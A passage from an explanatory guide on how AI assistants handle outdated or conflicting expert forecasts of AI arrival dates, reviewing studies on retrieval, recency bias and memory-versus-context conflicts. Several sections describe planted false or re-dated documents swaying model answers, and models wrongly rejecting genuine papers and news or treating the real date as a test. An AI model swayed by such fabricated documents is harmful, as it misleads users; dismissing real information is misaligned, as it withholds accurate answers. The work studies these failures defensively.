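Once the assistant has found a later round, its software should add a note saying so to the older passage. In another experiment, Ahmed and colleagues took 50 reversals and changed only the date on which the model was supposedly answering, not the old document. The answer should have switched once that date passed the reversal, but dates alone had little effect. When the researchers stated when the document stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched correctly in all 50 cases. Llama-3.1-70B did so in 47, or in all 50 when the information was in a small table. Smaller models improved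 less. For the 2023 survey, the note could be as short as "newest ESPAI result until September 2026, when AI Impacts published the December 2024 round".

### Do search and ranking systems favor pages that look recent?

Search engines often rank pages higher when they seem freshly updated. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) write in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* that many publishers take advantage of this, and that most updates are minor edits that reset the displayed date without changing the substance. They tested whether language models also favor pages that seem recently updated when reranking search results, which means reordering what a simpler search has found.

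Each of seven models first ranked 100 passages by relevance to a query. The researchers then gave the passages false publication dates, from January 1, 2025 for the lowest-ranked to 1926 for the highest-ranked, with each passage dated a year earlier than the one ranked just below it. When the models ranked the passages again, the average date of the top ten was 0.8 to 4.8 years later, depending on the model and the set of queries, and one passage moved 95 places.

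If dates alone had determined the order, the list would have reversed and the top ten would have become 90 years newer. The shift of up to 4.8 years is real but small by comparison, and relevance still mattered far more. Part of the shift may not reflect a preference for new pages, because the top ten started with the oldest dates and any reshuffling, even a random one, would have made them newer.

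A second test by Fang and colleagues partly avoids this problem. Four open models chose between two passages that human judges had rated equally relevant. The researchers then dated the chosen passage 1980 and the other 2025, and repeated the question with the passages in the same order. The models reversed up to 25% of their choices on average. Equally relevant passages are common for AI timelines, since several articles about the same survey answer the question equally well. A false date could then determine which one the model reads first.

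Those models are from 2024 or earlier, but document dates still affect newer ones. When Hu and colleagues swapped the dates on correct and outdated documents without changing the text, accuracy fell by 7.3 points. In a harder set that included planted false documents, swapping the web addresses lowered accuracy by 23.6 points. The models were using these labels to choose between documents, and relied on the source even more than the date.

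Sorting by date helps with old pages when the dates are right. Ahmed and colleagues built a reranker that combined relevance with recency and tested it on sets of one current and two outdated documents. It reduced the share of correct answers overturned by old documents by 4.6 to 10 percentage points. Without dates the benefit was small, and wrong dates could push an outdated document to the top. Sources on AI timelines should therefore be sorted by the date of their fieldwork, newest first, which the software can do only after something has read the pages.

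Hu and colleagues also tested republished claims. They gave outdated documents fresh dates, added some invented claims, and mixed both with ordinary search results. GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy was 65% when the only distractions were openly outdated documents, and 43% with this mixture. Reranking by relevance and date didn't help (40%). Accuracy rose to 58% when a model first judged whether each document was relevant, met the question's requirements and seemed reliable. With only openly outdated documents, the same filter made GPT-5.4-mini slightly less accurate. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of new dates from that of invented claims, but it supports adding the filter when search results may include recycled news.

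### Old forecasts under new dates

Old forecasts presented as new are easy to find. In October 2025, a technology blog presented the 2023 ESPAI as a survey released that month and wrote that there was "now" a 50% probability of HLMI by 2047. The blogger had correctly copied the figures, including the 2116 date for full automation, from a journal article about answers that were two years old, so checking the numbers would not have revealed the mistake. Researchers had answered the next round of the survey ten months before the post, but its results weren't out yet.

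On October 12, 2026, Auton AI News published *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026), about Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast. The article presents the change as news, although its own text dates the revision to January. The summary at the top gives 2034 as Kokotajlo's median for AGI, but a later paragraph gives it as his median for superintelligence. Other coverage, such as eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time*, had given 2034 only for superintelligence.

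The AI Futures Project lists Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI, as of January 2026, as December 2030. When *AI 2027* came out, his median was 2028 and his single most likely year was 2027, so his median had moved about two and a half years later, not seven. The group complained that several newspapers had mistaken the forecast displayed on its website for Kokotajlo's, when the default settings were Eli Lifland's. That mistake may be the source of the 2034 date.

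By October, the headline was also wrong about the direction of the change. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues had moved their medians for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks earlier by about 1.5 years, which puts Kokotajlo's in mid-2029. The August update by Lifland and colleagues moved Kokotajlo's date for the Automated Coder earlier again. Both updates were public when the headline appeared. An assistant that sorted its results by date in mid-October would have ranked the article above both updates and reported that Kokotajlo was becoming more cautious.

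An early 2026 article on the website TechBullion reports that a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2040, but the abstract by Grace and colleagues gives 2047. The article has the right survey year and number of respondents, which makes the claim look well sourced. The next round of the survey gave 2042, so 2040 looks more current than the correct date, and checking whether it sounded plausible wouldn't have caught the mistake.

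### A checklist for any forecast found by search

1. Find the organizer's or forecaster's own page and compare the figure. This catches TechBullion's 2040, which should be 2047, and Voss's 2034 for AGI, which should be December 2030.
2. Find out when people answered, from the text and not from the date on the page. The October 2025 blog post fails here because the researchers answered in October 2023, and so does Voss's headline, which reports a January forecast as October news.
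3. Check which milestone the date belongs to, and whether it is a median or a most likely year. Voss's article mixes up AGI with superintelligence and compares a most likely year with what it calls a median.
4. Check whose forecast it is. Kokotajlo and Lifland share a model but had AGI medians four years apart in January 2026.
5. Search for a later round from the same source, including one that has no published results yet. Kokotajlo had revised his forecast twice before Voss's article appeared, and AI Impacts had already questioned researchers again before the blog post.
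6. If the original page can't be found or opened, don't present the figure as current opinion. Use a source that passes the other checks, or name the article and explain that the figure is secondhand.

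## Getting the model to use the newer figure

Current models usually accept what they read on a retrieved page, even when it contradicts what they learned in training. An assistant that remembers 2047 and reads 2042 will therefore probably report 2042. But it would probably accept a wrong figure just as readily.

### When memory and a page disagree

Early experiments on this seemed to contradict each other, as Jeripity Venkata (2026) explains in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues replaced the correct name in a passage with a wrong one, and models kept their trained answer about 47% of the time. Xie and colleagues, in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, gave models fluent passages written to support a wrong answer, and the models switched to it about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata attributes the difference to how coherent the passages were,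 since swapping a name leaves the rest of the passage describing the original person.

Jeripity Venkata then tested five newer models on 450 factual questions, such as who directed a particular film. When the models saw a false statement before the question, they nearly always repeated it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%. In another version, the conversation already contained the model's own answer, and a new source contradicted it with the false statement. Claude switched to the false answer 85.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 84.0%.

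Models were less likely to change their answers about well-known facts. After giving its own answer, Llama 4 Maverick changed it in 85% of cases for the most obscure subjects (measured by Wikipedia page views) but only 54% for the most popular. Although people who follow AI forecasts know the 2047 date well, it is obscure by Wikipedia's standards, so most models should switch to the newer figure fairly easily.

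The 98% figures may be too high for AI timelines. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, a 2026 write-up of a keynote talk, describes experiments in which models were less likely to update facts that change regularly than facts that never change. Expert forecasts keep changing, whereas Jeripity Venkata's questions were mostly about fixed facts, such as a film's director.

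How a developer presents the new figure also affects whether the model uses it. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested 31 open models on prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". Larger models generally gave the memorized answer more often. But wording could matter more than size. Rephrasing the question to begin "Of course, the capital of" changed one model's reliance on memory by 95 percentage points. Replacing the bare false statement with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens made all 31 models more likely to use the information in the prompt, typically by 19 points.

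An assistant's software should give the model the whole paragraph that reports a survey, including who answered and when, rather than just a line containing "2042". This makes the model more likely to use the figure, whether or not the figure is correct.

Models trained after September 2026 may have learned both dates but can still give the old one. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) examined four open models, counting only cases where a model had shown it could produce the newer fact. The models still gave the outdated fact in 4% to 10% of those cases. Replacing the internal values at a single layer corrected 72% to 85% of these errors, which suggests that the models had stored the newer fact but failed to use it.

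### Doubting real news and believing false news

The same model can reject true reports and accept false ones, depending on the task. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) asked four recent models whether individual news passages from after their training were fabricated. The models flagged 98% of the invented passages, but also 46% of the genuine ones. The rate for genuine passages ranged from 20% for GLM-5.3 Flash to 68% for Claude Sonnet 5.

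Most of that suspicion disappeared when the task was to make a forecast. When a model's original forecast contradicted an invented article, adding that one article reversed the forecast 82% of the time on stock questions and 74% of the time on questions from prediction markets and a forecasting benchmark. Doubts about the invented event appeared in the models' written reasoning in only about 4% to 6% of cases.

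A model can't check from memory whether something happened after its training data ended, so real and invented news look equally unfamiliar to it. Asking the model "Is this survey result genuine?" is a poor filter because it could throw out nearly half of the real results. Models do better when they can compare passages. When told that exactly one of five was fabricated, they identified it 94% of the time. In practice, an assistant is never told how many passages are fabricated, but it can compare a news article with the survey organizer's own page.

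Research papers, where survey results often appear, raise the same problem. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, asked models to judge whether references were real without looking anything up. GPT-5.1, whose training data ends in September 2024, called 41% of real papers from 2021 to 2023 fake, compared with 76% of those from 2024 and 2025 and 99% of those from 2025 alone. If a user mentions the 2042 result with search switched off, such a model could reject it and give the older figure of 2047 instead.

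Newer models did better, but a later cutoff was only part of the reason. GPT-5.4, with a cutoff 11 months later, still called 41% of the 2024 and 2025 papers fake. Claude Opus 4.7 called only 7% of them fake, the same rate as for older papers. It also accepted 84% of real papers whose authors it could not recall, so it wasn't relying on memory alone.

Letting a model look papers up can make it more likely to reject real ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly flagged 13% of real papers as fake when working from memory and 43% when it could use a checking tool. Kim and colleagues found that models with such tools tended to call a paper fake as soon as one lookup found no match, although every database has gaps. An assistant that fails to find the latest ESPAI results in one place should look elsewhere before deciding they don't exist.

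### What year the model assumes it is

Without other information, a model tends to behave as if the end of its training data were the present. In November 2025, for example, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tested Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release, and its replies denied that the year was 2025 (Storyboard18, *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'*, 2025). Its training data ended in 2024, and at first it had no internet connection (dig.watch, *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*). The replies accused Karpathy of trickery until the model got access to current information.

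Search doesn't fully solve the problem. In February 2026, the blogger jefftk published extracts from Gemini 3 Pro's user-visible reasoning in *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*. When asked which language models were at the frontier, the model searched, found pages about GPT-5.2 and Grok 4, and described these real systems as fictional. In another case, it was given the correct date and treated the date as further evidence of a test. It still nearly always reached a reasonable answer, but it used a lot of time and tokens.

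Models may be especially likely to mistake pages about AI timelines for fiction. *AI 2027*, for example, is written as a series of dated events in the near future. A true report that AI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 could look much the same to a model trained only on text up to 2024. If the model takes that report for fiction, it may also dismiss any forecasts on the page. None of these studies tested this, but jefftk's example about new AI models comes close.

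The assumed year also affects simple arithmetic. In the Cybernews poll of October 2026, some researchers expected AGI within two years, or by October 2028. A model that assumes it is 2024 could calculate the date as 2026. It could also treat the October 2023 survey as about a year old when it is more than three years old.

van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, measured the assumed year in two ways. The first was to ask for it. The second used verb tense: given the words "In 2019 there", a model should continue with "was", and given "In 2040 there", with "will". The year at which present and future verbs become more likely than past ones shows where the model places the present. For 13 models that had not yet been trained as assistants, this year was on average within about 10 months of the end of their training data.

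The researchers then added a sentence stating the current year to the system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before the conversation. They tried every year from 1900 to 2250 on versions of OLMo 2, a small open model.

| Training of the model | Stated year matched the prompt | Year implied by verb tense matched the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant training | 50.7% | 1.4% |
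| Assistant training that included a year in the system prompt | 94.6% | 1.7% |

A model can state the right year while still using verb tenses that fit the old one. Larger models did not reliably fix this. Qwen3.5-27B stated the right year every time and used a matching verb tense 53% of the time, while Qwen3.5-9B used a matching tense only 1% of the time.

These results probably exaggerate the problem for a real assistant, which only has to shift its assumed year forward by one or two, not to 1900 or 2250. When the prompt set the year to 2029, six years after OLMo 2's training data ended, both measures came out at 2029. The match could be luck, because this is only one target year and the verb-tense year stayed between 2019 and 2030 whatever year was in the prompt. The experiment also didn't test whether the verb-tense year affects how a model treats retrieved pages.

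### What an application developer can do

Anyone who builds an app on someone else's model can write the system prompt and control what the model reads. Today's date belongs in the prompt so that the model can work out how old a survey is, as well as write search queries.

The evidence for mentioning the training cutoff is more mixed. Kim and colleagues briefly reminded the model that its training data had a cutoff, and told it to answer "uncertain" if a paper might be too recent or if it couldn't confidently recall the paper.

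| Model | Real new papers called fake, without reminder | With reminder | "Uncertain" about new papers | "Uncertain" about old papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 76% | 0% | 94% | 53% |
| Qwen3-235B | 81% | 0% | 100% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60% | 47% | 19% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19% | 10% | 49% | 9% |

The second column of percentages covers only the papers that a model still judged. GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-235B stopped making false accusations mainly because they stopped judging, even for many papers they should have recognized. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 became much more cautious about new papers but not about old ones.

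The reminder gave neither the cutoff date nor the current date, and it let the model answer "uncertain". An assistant with search can look up the claim instead, so its prompt could read: "Today is December 5, 2026. Your training data ends in June 2026. Later events and publications will be unfamiliar to you but may be real. Check them against their original source." None of these experiments tested a prompt like this, and its effect will probably vary between models.

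Developers can also tell the model which source to follow. In an experiment by Jeripity Venkata, models told to answer only from the document repeated its false statement nearly 100% of the time. When told to use their own knowledge, they repeated it between 6% and 71% of the time, depending on the model. These instructions change the model's answers, but neither suits AI timelines. Telling the model to use its own knowledge brings back the older figure, 2047. Telling it to trust the document makes it more likely to repeat outdated pages, as Ahmed and colleagues found with reversed medical and legal guidance.

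A better instruction is to compare fieldwork dates: "If two results come from the same survey and concern the same milestone, treat the one with the later fieldwork as current, and give the date of each." This works whether the newer figure is in the model's memory or on the page. The evidence for it is indirect, and weaker models may not manage the comparison. In *MINED*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave an outdated passage and a question about the present to 15 models that handle both images and text. The share of correct answers ranged from 6% for LLaVA-v1.5 to 84% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

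Models are less likely to change an answer once they have given it, so the software should search before the model writes anything about expert opinion. If the assistant has already said 2047 in the conversation, the software can send the question and the new passages to the model in a fresh request that leaves out that answer.

### What requires access to the model's weights

Fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples), continued training on new text and direct editing all change the model's weights. The model's maker can do all three, and so can an application developer if the model is open. Application developers usually have no direct access to the weights of a commercial model.

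Fine-tuning can change the year a model states without teaching it about more recent events. Van Adrichem and colleagues fine-tuned eight versions of OLMo 2 on examples in which they had shifted every year by a fixed amount. All eight then stated the target year or came within one year of it. The year implied by their verb tenses matched the target in only one version, and it stayed at 2022 when the target was 2223. A model fine-tuned this way could give the current year as 2026 and still give 2047 as the current forecast, which is arguably worse than stating that its knowledge ends earlier.

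Continued training on recent text is more promising because it supplies new facts along with a new date. OLMo 2's training began with a large general collection of web text and then moved to a smaller, curated one. During the second stage, the verb-tense year moved from 2021 to 2023 in the smaller version of the model and from 2022 to 2024 in the larger one. The counts of years and verb tenses in the training text shifted in the same direction, so the text is the likely cause.

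Training a model on the newer forecast won't necessarily stop it from giving the older one. Pages giving the older figure, 2047, will outnumber those giving 2042 for some time, and *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* shows that a model can learn a newer fact and still produce the older one. Including training text that gives each forecast with its fieldwork date would probably help the model learn them as results from different times rather than as competing answers.

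Editing the weights directly changes one fact at a time. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues found that this worked for single updates to two older models. But in van Adrichem and colleagues' experiments, edits that corrected the year a model stated barely changed the year implied by its verb tenses, and vice versa. Replacing 2047 with 2042 would also create a new error, because researchers did give 2047 in October 2023.

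### Working through 2047 and 2042

If an assistant has 2047 in memory and retrieves a page that gives 2042, it should first check whether the two dates answer the same question. These two are comparable, because both are ESPAI results for the year by which researchers as a group saw a 50% chance of HLMI.

The assistant should then check when each survey was done. According to the page, researchers answered in December 2024. The assistant may remember that the 2047 figure comes from October 2023, but it should confirm this in the abstract by Grace and colleagues, since models often learn a figure without its date. The two figures don't conflict, because researchers gave them in different years.

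The assistant can then report both forecasts in date order: "In October 2023, AI researchers gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. In December 2024, AI researchers put that date at 2042." The newer answers are now two years old, so the assistant shouldn't introduce them with "experts now think".

The same comparison gives different results for other pages that the search might find.

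| What the page gives | How it relates to 2047 in memory | What the assistant should do |
|---|---|---|
| 2042 for HLMI, ESPAI, December 2024 | A later answer to the same question | Report both, with their dates |
| 2040 for HLMI, "a 2023 survey" of 2,778 researchers | A contradiction, since one survey round has only one published result | Check the organizers' paper, which gives 2047 |
| 2098 for FAOL, ESPAI, December 2024 | A different milestone | Report it separately |
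| 2050 for AGI, LEAP, spring 2026 | Different experts and a different milestone | Report it separately, with its condition |

The 2040 figure is the hardest case because the figure in the model's memory is correct and the one on the retrieved page is wrong. A model would get this case wrong if it always used the retrieved figure, or if it always chose the earlier date on the assumption that experts' forecasts keep moving closer.

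## How uncertain to be about what experts think now

Sometimes an assistant has nothing newer than an old survey. Search may be off, or it may work but find that the researchers surveyed by ESPAI last answered in December 2024. The assistant then has to judge how far expert opinion could have moved since the survey, which is separate from how unsure the experts were when they answered.

### Two kinds of doubt

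In October 2023, researchers gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The gap between those years reflects the experts' own doubt about when HLMI will arrive. That doubt is part of their opinion, so an assistant should report it unchanged. The assistant also has a separate doubt about whether the experts would still give those years. A new survey could remove most of the assistant's doubt even if the experts were as unsure as before.

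An assistant that widens the experts' range to include its own doubt about what they think now misreports their views. Suppose every member of a panel was nearly certain in 2024 that AI would arrive between 2040 and 2044. Since then, they may all have kept that view, or they may all have moved to 2030 to 2034. An assistant that reports "2030 to 2044" makes the panel seem unsure, when its members are nearly certain in either case. It also makes 2037 look like a typical answer, though no member expects AI to arrive that year.

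Both doubts do count if the user wants to know when AI will arrive and is willing to trust today's experts. In that case the variances (a measure of spread) add up:

Var(T) = E[Var(T | O)] + Var(E[T | O])

T is the arrival date and O is what the experts now believe. E[Var(T | O)] is the experts' own uncertainty, averaged over the opinions they might hold today. Var(E[T | O]) is the assistant's uncertainty about what the experts' average date is now. Their sum, Var(T), is how uncertain the user should be about the arrival date, so an assistant can't present it as the experts' view.

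Some parts of a forecast also go out of date faster than others. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the 10% year moved by two years and the median by 13. An old 10% year may therefore be a better guide to current opinion than an old median, partly because the 10% year is so near that it can't move much earlier.

The spread of answers from several models doesn't measure how likely those answers are to be out of date. In Kauk's test, the models' answers agreed far more closely than the researchers' did, and models trained on the same old surveys can all be out of date.

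### Three ways to adjust an old median

Suppose an assistant uses researchers' December 2024 forecast of 2042 for HLMI to estimate what the same researchers would answer in December 2026.

The simplest option is to keep the date at 2042. Portfolio comes close to this. It notes that the answers were more than 18 months old at publication but says this didn't make them less important.

Another option is to subtract the recent average shift. The date moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys and 5 years earlier between those of 2023 and 2024. Each interval was about 14 months, so the average is 9 years per 14 months:

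24 / 14 ≈ 1.71 intervals

2042 − 9 × 1.71 ≈ 2027

The third option is to shrink the time remaining. Researchers put HLMI 38 years away in 2022 (counting from the corrected date of 2060), 24 years away in 2023 and 18 years away in 2024. The wait shrank to 63% of its previous length and then to 75%, which averages out at a factor of √(18 / 38) ≈ 0.69 per interval:

18 × 0.69^1.71 ≈ 9.5 years

2026 + 9.5 ≈ 2036

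All three estimates start from the same survey results but differ by up to 15 years. The two that extrapolate use only two intervals, and their results change considerably depending on which intervals are chosen.

| Intervals used | Subtracting years | Shrinking the wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 to 2023 only | 2020 | 2034 |
| Both since 2022 | 2027 | 2036 |
| 2023 to 2024 only | 2033 | 2037 |
| Whole record since 2016 | 2037 | 2040 |

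Subtraction is the least believable. It implies that researchers now see even odds that HLMI already exists or is about to, and running it for another two years gives a date around 2011. Shrinking the wait can't produce a date in the past, but it assumes that each interval removes the same share of the wait, and that share has already fallen from 37% to 25%.

As a small test, we can use only the survey's 2022 and 2023 results to see how well each method predicts the December 2024 answer, which was 2042.

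| Method | Prediction for December 2024 | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the date | 2047 | 5 years too late |
| Subtract the last shift | 2034 | 8 years too early |
| Shrink the wait | 2039 | 3 years too early |

The result fell between the predictions from holding the date and from shrinking the wait. All three methods would have failed one interval earlier. The date had moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, so each method would have predicted that researchers in October 2023 would say about 2060, but they said 2047. Extrapolation could detect the trend only after the biggest shift had happened.

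The LEAP experts' conditional median of 2050 for AGI is a rough outside check. They are different people from the ESPAI researchers, and their milestone should be easier to reach than HLMI because it leaves out physical work. Their answer is hard to reconcile with the idea that expert opinion in general has moved to 2027. It doesn't rule out 2036 for the ESPAI researchers, who might well have given an earlier or later date if asked LEAP's question.

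### Treating the shifts as drift

An assistant can also avoid predicting a direction and ask only how far the median might have wandered. This treats opinion as a random walk, in which each 14-month interval brings a shift of typical size that is as likely to be later as earlier. The usual measure of typical size is the root mean square, which ignores direction:

√((13² + 5²) / 2) ≈ 10 years

Independent shifts partly cancel out, so the uncertainty grows with the square root of time. Over two years it comes to:

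10 × √1.71 ≈ 13 years

The current median would then be between about 2029 and 2055. If the shifts follow a bell curve, this range should contain the true median about two thirds of the time.

The 2047 date that current models have in memory is now 38 months old. The same calculation gives it an uncertainty of about 16 years either way, or 2031 to 2063.

These ranges are much less certain than their precision suggests. With only two observed shifts, a standard 95% interval for the typical shift runs from about 5 to 62 years. Including the quiet years from 2016 to 2022 cuts the two-year uncertainty from 13 years to about 7. The calculation also assumes that one 14-month period is much like another, but shifts in opinion probably depend more on events than on how much time has passed. AI Impacts called the months before the 2023 survey "eventful", and ChatGPT came out during them.

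The shifts may also not be independent. Both observed shifts went in the same direction, and if shifts tend to continue that way, the uncertainty grows in proportion to time, reaching about 17 years after two years. But if part of each shift is noise from who happened to reply, some of it should reverse in the next round, and the true uncertainty is smaller.

A symmetrical range is also wrong at the early end, because the remaining wait can't shrink below zero but can grow by decades. Measuring shifts as percentages of the remaining wait fixes this. If researchers hadn't changed their forecast date, the wait in December 2026 would be 16 years. The same two shifts, measured as percentages and ignoring their direction, suggest dividing or multiplying that wait by about 1.6. This gives a range of 2036 to 2051, which is narrower and leans toward later dates.

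Errors about the model's cutoff matter less here, because this calculation uses the time since the fieldwork, and the model may know the fieldwork date exactly. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model may know about events up to a few months after its stated cutoff, because developers can add later material such as users' ratings of answers. But even a three-month error in the time since the fieldwork would change the 13-year figure by less than a year.

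### The dispute over extrapolation

The case for extrapolating is that most recent revisions have been toward earlier dates, including those over both ESPAI intervals and those that several forecasters made in November 2026. If people keep revising in the same direction, it seems they should notice and make the rest of the revision at once. *Somewhat against “just update all the way”* describes and argues against this advice, which is common among people interested in rationality.

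The main objection comes from probability theory. A forecaster who expects to raise a probability next year already has a reason to raise it now, so the present probability should equal the average of the probabilities the forecaster might hold later. On this view, competent experts have already made any foreseeable shift, so an outsider shouldn't be able to predict their next one.

That argument is right about averages, but it doesn't rule out predictable directions. Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, gives an example in which someone's estimate is 42% and will rise 80% of the time. A version for AI timelines could work like this. A forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that next year's models will be impressive. If they are, the forecaster will give HLMI a 50% chance by 2040, and if they aren't, 10%. Today's forecast should be:

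0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

The forecast has a four-in-five chance of rising by 8 points and a one-in-five chance of falling by 32. These average out to no change, so the forecaster has no reason to move from 42% now, even though a rise is more likely.

The same rule limits how much anyone can expect their probability to change. Carlsmith points out that nobody should think their probability is more than 50% likely to double later, or more than 10% likely to grow tenfold. LEAP's experts put about 20% on AGI by 2039, so they can't reasonably think they will probably end up at 40%.

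Lewis (2023), in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, extends the point to forecasts of dates. Many of these forecasts, including AI timelines, have a long tail of late years. New evidence will usually move the average date earlier, toward the most likely one, and occasionally move it much later. A series of small moves toward earlier dates is therefore compatible with good forecasting.

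This helps less with the ESPAI's headline figure, which is a median. A forecaster thinks the event is equally likely to come before or after their median date, so if they learned the true date, their median would be equally likely to move earlier or later. Two moves in a row would then go in the same direction about half the time. With only partial evidence, the odds can differ.

The rule also describes one ideal forecaster, whereas each ESPAI round combines the answers of many people, most of whom had not thought much about the subject. Such a group may not have accounted for every foreseeable shift. A comment under Carlsmith's essay gives an example from economics, where market forecasts of interest rates seemed to change predictably. The commenter argues that even rational forecasters can make predictable revisions when the thing they are learning about changes slowly.

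Extrapolators can look better than they are while a trend lasts. Lewis imagines ten events that each have a 90% chance. Someone who says 99% for all of them will see the crowd move toward their forecast about nine times and will seem to be ahead of it. But the one miss adds so much error that their Brier score (the squared error of the probabilities, where lower is better) is 0.196, compared with 0.180 for the crowd.

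Forecasts have also moved later, sometimes quickly. The AI Futures Project's forecasts did so in December 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2027 in January 2025 to the end of 2029 that August, and to December 2030 by January 2026. Anyone who extrapolated that trend would have expected his median to be later still by April, but he moved it about a year and a half earlier.

An extrapolation of Metaculus forecasts failed even more clearly. A forum user fitted a straight line to the site's predicted dates for strong AGI and found them moving 5.5 years earlier each year. At that rate, the predicted date would match the current date on October 9, 2025. Forecasts made from 2022 onward gave a rate of 16 years per year and a match on October 31, 2023. Both days passed, and in autumn 2026 the site's median for general AI was still four years away.

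### When forecasters predicted a forecast

Lewis quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wondering whether Metaculus would do better if its users predicted what their own forecast would be three years later. Metaculus (2020) tried something similar in question 4815, which asked when top forecasters would, on July 1, 2022, expect the first AGI. The question drew 81 forecasters between July 15, 2020 and April 26, 2022.

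The crowd's median prediction was May 2035, and the middle half of its distribution ran from May 2031 to October 2040. The answer was June 2030, almost five years before the median and 11 months before the middle half began, even though people could still revise their predictions nine weeks before the date in question.

Even a well-calibrated crowd should see a result below its lower quartile a quarter of the time, so this one is weak evidence of bias, though people who favor extrapolation can cite it as a crowd's failure to foresee a shift toward earlier dates. It is better evidence that opinion is hard to predict, even for people who are trying to. The result also shouldn't go in the same series as the Metaculus medians of 2047 (October 2021) and 2039 (2023), because June 2030 is so much earlier that it probably comes from an easier AGI question or a selected group of forecasters.

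AI progress since the experts answered is a better reason to expect an earlier date. They would have allowed for progress they could foresee, but only based on what they knew in December 2024. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that by November 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's research organization were doing the equivalent of 5.7 days of work for each day worked by a person. Few of the respondents can have been sure in 2024 that this would happen. A model whose training data ends in June 2026 won't have that figure, but its data covers 18 months of AI progress that the respondents hadn't seen, much of it faster than forecasters expected.

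That argument supports claims about which way expert opinion has moved much better than claims about how far. In the LEAP panel, opinion shifted only modestly during nine months of fast progress. The share of experts who thought AI would most likely be a "technology of the century" by 2040 rose from 38% to 53%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, but most panelists stayed within one level of their earlier answer.

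### Can models tell which facts have probably changed?

An assistant can allow for a figure's age only if it recognizes that the figure can go out of date. Models are fairly good at this when asked directly. For *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) collected real questions that users had asked a chat assistant. Linguists labeled each question by whether its answer stays the same ("evergreen") or can change ("mutable"). The researchers then asked 12 models to sort the questions in seven languages. The scores below are weighted F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and reaches 1 when every answer is right.

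| System | Score |
|---|---|
| Small classifier trained for the task | 0.906 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.875 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.807 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.674 |
| Random guessing | 0.637 |
| Phi-3 medium (long-context version) | 0.366 |

These models are now old, and newer ones may do better. But the test used only factual questions, so it doesn't show how models would classify a question about what experts expect.

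The models' uncertainty was a much poorer guide than their stated judgment. Pletenev and colleagues compared this uncertainty with the linguists' labels on 400 questions and found correlations between 0.17 and 0.35, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

Recognizing that an answer can change is also not enough to tell whether it has changed. When the researchers used only the classifier's evergreen score to predict whether Llama 3.1 8B had answered correctly, the predictions were close to chance on six older tests. Those tests have dated answer keys, which can mark an outdated answer as right, so the results may understate how useful the score is.

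Elbadry and colleagues found that their six models were, on average, less sure of outdated answers than of correct current ones, and least sure of invented ones. But the confidence levels overlapped a lot. A filter that flagged unusually uncertain answers missed 55% of the outdated ones, and the models were more confident in 31% of the outdated answers than in a typical correct answer.

Their probe of the models' internal values does far better, but the models seem to make little use of the signal it reads. When the researchers removed that signal from Llama 2, none of 300 answers changed, and in two other models fewer than 10% changed. A developer with access to the weights might use such a probe to trigger a warning. There is no good evidence yet that a model can use the signal when a user asks whether its information is still current.

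An assistant should therefore treat every expert forecast as changeable and work out its age from the fieldwork date and today's date.

### What an assistant without search can say

An assistant can state the last result it knows as a fact about the past, which stays true however far opinion has moved, and give the experts' distribution unchanged. It can add that it doesn't know what they think now, and that their median moved by 13 years and then by 5 over the last two intervals of about 14 months each. This is more informative than a general warning that the information may be out of date.

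The assistant can also say that experts' current date is more likely to have moved earlier than later, if it cites recent AI progress as the reason and says this is an inference. It shouldn't offer 2027 as an estimate of current expert opinion. If a user insists on a single estimate and the assistant knows the 2024 result, any year between 2036 and 2042 is reasonable. Shrinking the wait gives 2036 and holding the date gives 2042, and the result of the one survey round that can test these methods fell between their predictions. The date experts would actually give now could still be a decade outside that range.

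An assistant that knows only the 2023 result should be even less sure, because its figure is 14 months older. For other sources, the margin of uncertainty should be based on how much their own estimates have shifted in the past.

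## Writing the answer: dated claims and the range of views

After a successful search, an assistant might write "Experts expect AGI around 2050." The year is correct for LEAP's experts in spring 2026, but most readers will still misunderstand the sentence. The assistant can prevent this by writing a dated claim, which includes who answered, how many people answered, when they answered, what they were forecasting, which statistic the number is, and what condition the forecast depends on.

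### Rewriting the sentence

The vaguest word in the sentence is "experts", so the assistant can start there:

*"The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects AGI around 2050."*

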